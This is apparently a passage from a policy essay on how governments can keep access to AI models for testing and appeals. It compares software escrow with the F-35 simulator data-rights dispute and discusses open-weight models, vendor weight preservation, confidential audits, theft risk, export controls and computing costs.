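To evaluate the F-35 fighter, Pentagon testers needed software controlled by its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. In the Joint Simulation Environment, pilots use actual aircraft software to fly simulated missions against defenses that the military can't reproduce on a test range. Robert Behler, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, told a U.S. House hearing in November 2019 that the simulator was the only place outside combat to evaluate the aircraft adequately against a peer adversary. The government team building it needed "F-35 In-a-Box", Lockheed Martin's digital model of the aircraft.

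Lieutenant General Eric Fick, who ran the F-35 program, testified that a dispute over the intellectual property in nine algorithms inside this model had "held up" the first attempts to integrate it. The government's rights depended largely on who had paid to develop the algorithms, under the same rules that governed Project Maven's data rights. To get the work started, the government accepted less than government purpose rights but reserved its right to challenge Lockheed's claim. Its auditors couldn't confirm from Lockheed's records that the company had paid for all of the development. The contracting officer then ruled for the government, and Lockheed appealed. Fick said that the program had originally left such data out of its plans "because we didn't think we would ever need them".

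The dispute was only one cause of a long delay. The program office took over the simulator from Lockheed in 2015 and expected to complete it in 2017. In fiscal 2021, testers still had 64 simulated trials to run, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a report from the office Behler had led. DOT&E found that the government team had underestimated the work. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, the program office judged in August 2020 that the simulator did not fully represent the aircraft and could not be used for further testing until fixed. This delayed the decision on full production. Lockheed acknowledged the earlier holdup but said the dispute was no longer slowing the work, according to Aviation Week's *Dispute Not Stalling F-35 Testing System, Lockheed Martin Says*.

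Defense One's *Data-rights fight may delay training on Air Force's new F-35 simulator* (2023) reported in July that the disagreement might keep the newest software out of another simulator, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Testers finished the trials that September. The F-35 Joint Program Office (2024) announced a settlement the following April that let the military services run the simulator at their own sites and start integrating current aircraft software.

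Even so, the testers depend on new deliveries. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers fiscal 2025, reports that the program had ordered only one more copy of the digital model beyond a release due the next year. DOT&E called this "unacceptable" and recommended paying for a copy with every release of new capabilities. Preparing a copy is also slow. The government began integrating one version in August 2024 and planned to have it approved for testing in early fiscal 2027, more than two years later.

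A language model is far easier to install than a simulated fighter, but its developer may replace it more often. An agency that pays for only one deposit at the start of a contract could soon hold a model that nobody uses. Before signing, the agency should price later deposits and the work of getting each one running.

### Installed and open-weight models

Escrow can be less necessary when the government has a copy of the model on its own network that the vendor can't change remotely. Testers can ask this copy as many questions as the hardware allows, without the vendor seeing them. Tillipman describes Anthropic as the first leading AI company on US classified networks, but the company has said that it does not share its weights. A government can host a model without being able to open the weights file or having permission to study it, so the contract has to state who controls the encryption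 keys, whether testers may examine the model's internals and whether the agency may keep old versions.

With an open-weight model, the agency can download the weights, record the hash and keep the file. It needs no escrow agent, and it keeps its copy even if the developer goes bankrupt or retires the model. It also has the white-box access that closed vendors refuse. However, an integrator may have retrained the public model for the agency, and the download doesn't include the integrator's instructions, filter and search tool. The contract should require the integrator to hand over those parts and any altered weights. An agency that chooses an open-weight model only because it can keep the weights might end up with a worse chatbot, so it should compare the models' answers first.

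### Weights that the vendor keeps

In November 2025, Anthropic took on part of an escrow agent's work when it committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

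This commitment gives a buyer no access by itself. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies, and says only that the company hopes to make them public again "at some point". The guarantee also lasts only as long as the company exists, whereas ordinary escrow would release a deposit to the customer when the company ceased to exist. Anthropic also can't preserve instructions and filters that an integrator keeps on its own servers.

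The commitment makes a cheaper contract term possible. A developer that has kept the weights could promise that, until the deadline for appeals has passed, it will put a retired version back into service for testing on request, for example within 30 days and for two weeks at a time. The agency would pay for the computing. This would cover most reruns of past decisions without creating another copy of the weights, though the agency would have to trust the developer to restore the right version. A published hash of the weights would help a trusted inspector check that it had.

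For white-box work, a vendor could let evaluators inspect the weights in a secure room on its premises, as Casper and colleagues suggest. The evaluators could bring their own methods and leave with results but no copy of the model. But the vendor might learn what they were looking for, and it could end the visit unless the contract guaranteed them time on site.

Protected hardware could keep both the vendor's model and the evaluator's test questions secret. *TRUCE* (2024) proposes that the vendor encrypt the model and the evaluator encrypt the questions so that only a sealed part of the computer can unlock them. That part then runs the test and releases the results. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) gives a further reason for secrecy when an agency uses AI to score grant applications. Applicants who could study the model and the scoring rules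 might learn to game them, even if the agency runs the model itself. Brundage and colleagues still list confidential evaluation of larger models as a research priority.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system that doesn't need a third party, because finding one that both sides accept is difficult and often too expensive. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment that fixes the weights without revealing them. An auditor then requests a particular calculation, and the developer returns the answer with a mathematical proof that it did the calculation correctly on those weights. The method hides the weights and the training data but reveals the model's architecture (its overall design). It suits an auditor with a precise question better than one who is exploring, since each new idea requires another calculation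 and proof.

### Theft, export controls, competitors and cost

Every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target, and an escrow agent may have weaker security than a leading developer. To reduce this risk, the developer could encrypt the deposit and split the key into three parts, any two of which open it. The developer would keep one part and give the others to the agent and an independent arbitrator. No party could then open the deposit alone, but the agent and the arbitrator could still open it together if the developer went bankrupt.

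But somebody has to decrypt the model to run it. Protected hardware reduces the exposure, although *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cautions that it is unclear how well such methods would stop auditors from extracting the weights. Developers of the most capable models can reasonably refuse to let a copy leave their premises.

Export controls would hurt foreign buyers most. A European agency might be unable to retrieve weights held in escrow in the United States, and a US developer might need its government's permission to deposit weights in Europe. Escrow might not have helped American agencies during Anthropic's forced withdrawals in June 2026 either, because an American escrow agent has to obey the same government.

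Competitors would also like to see a leading model's weights. The release terms can reduce the risk that they obtain them by specifying the laboratory, the permitted tests and where the tests take place, and by forbidding copies. Developers may object less to depositing a retired model, since it is probably worth less to a rival, though it could still be dangerous if stolen.

Storage is the cheapest part of escrow. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, would take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model, however, normally requires loading all of it into the memory of specialized processors. If each processor holds 80 gigabytes, the weights alone need 13, and 16 would leave some working space. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour each, 16 processors would cost about $16,000 for a two-week test and $420,000 for a year of continuous service, before salaries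 and security.

Many agencies can therefore afford a rerun after an appeal but cannot afford to keep a whole replacement service ready. For a chatbot that only explains the rules, complete logs and a tested substitute from another developer would be better value than full escrow. Full escrow makes more sense for a system that decides who receives benefits, because a court may want to know years later how the old version treated a claimant.
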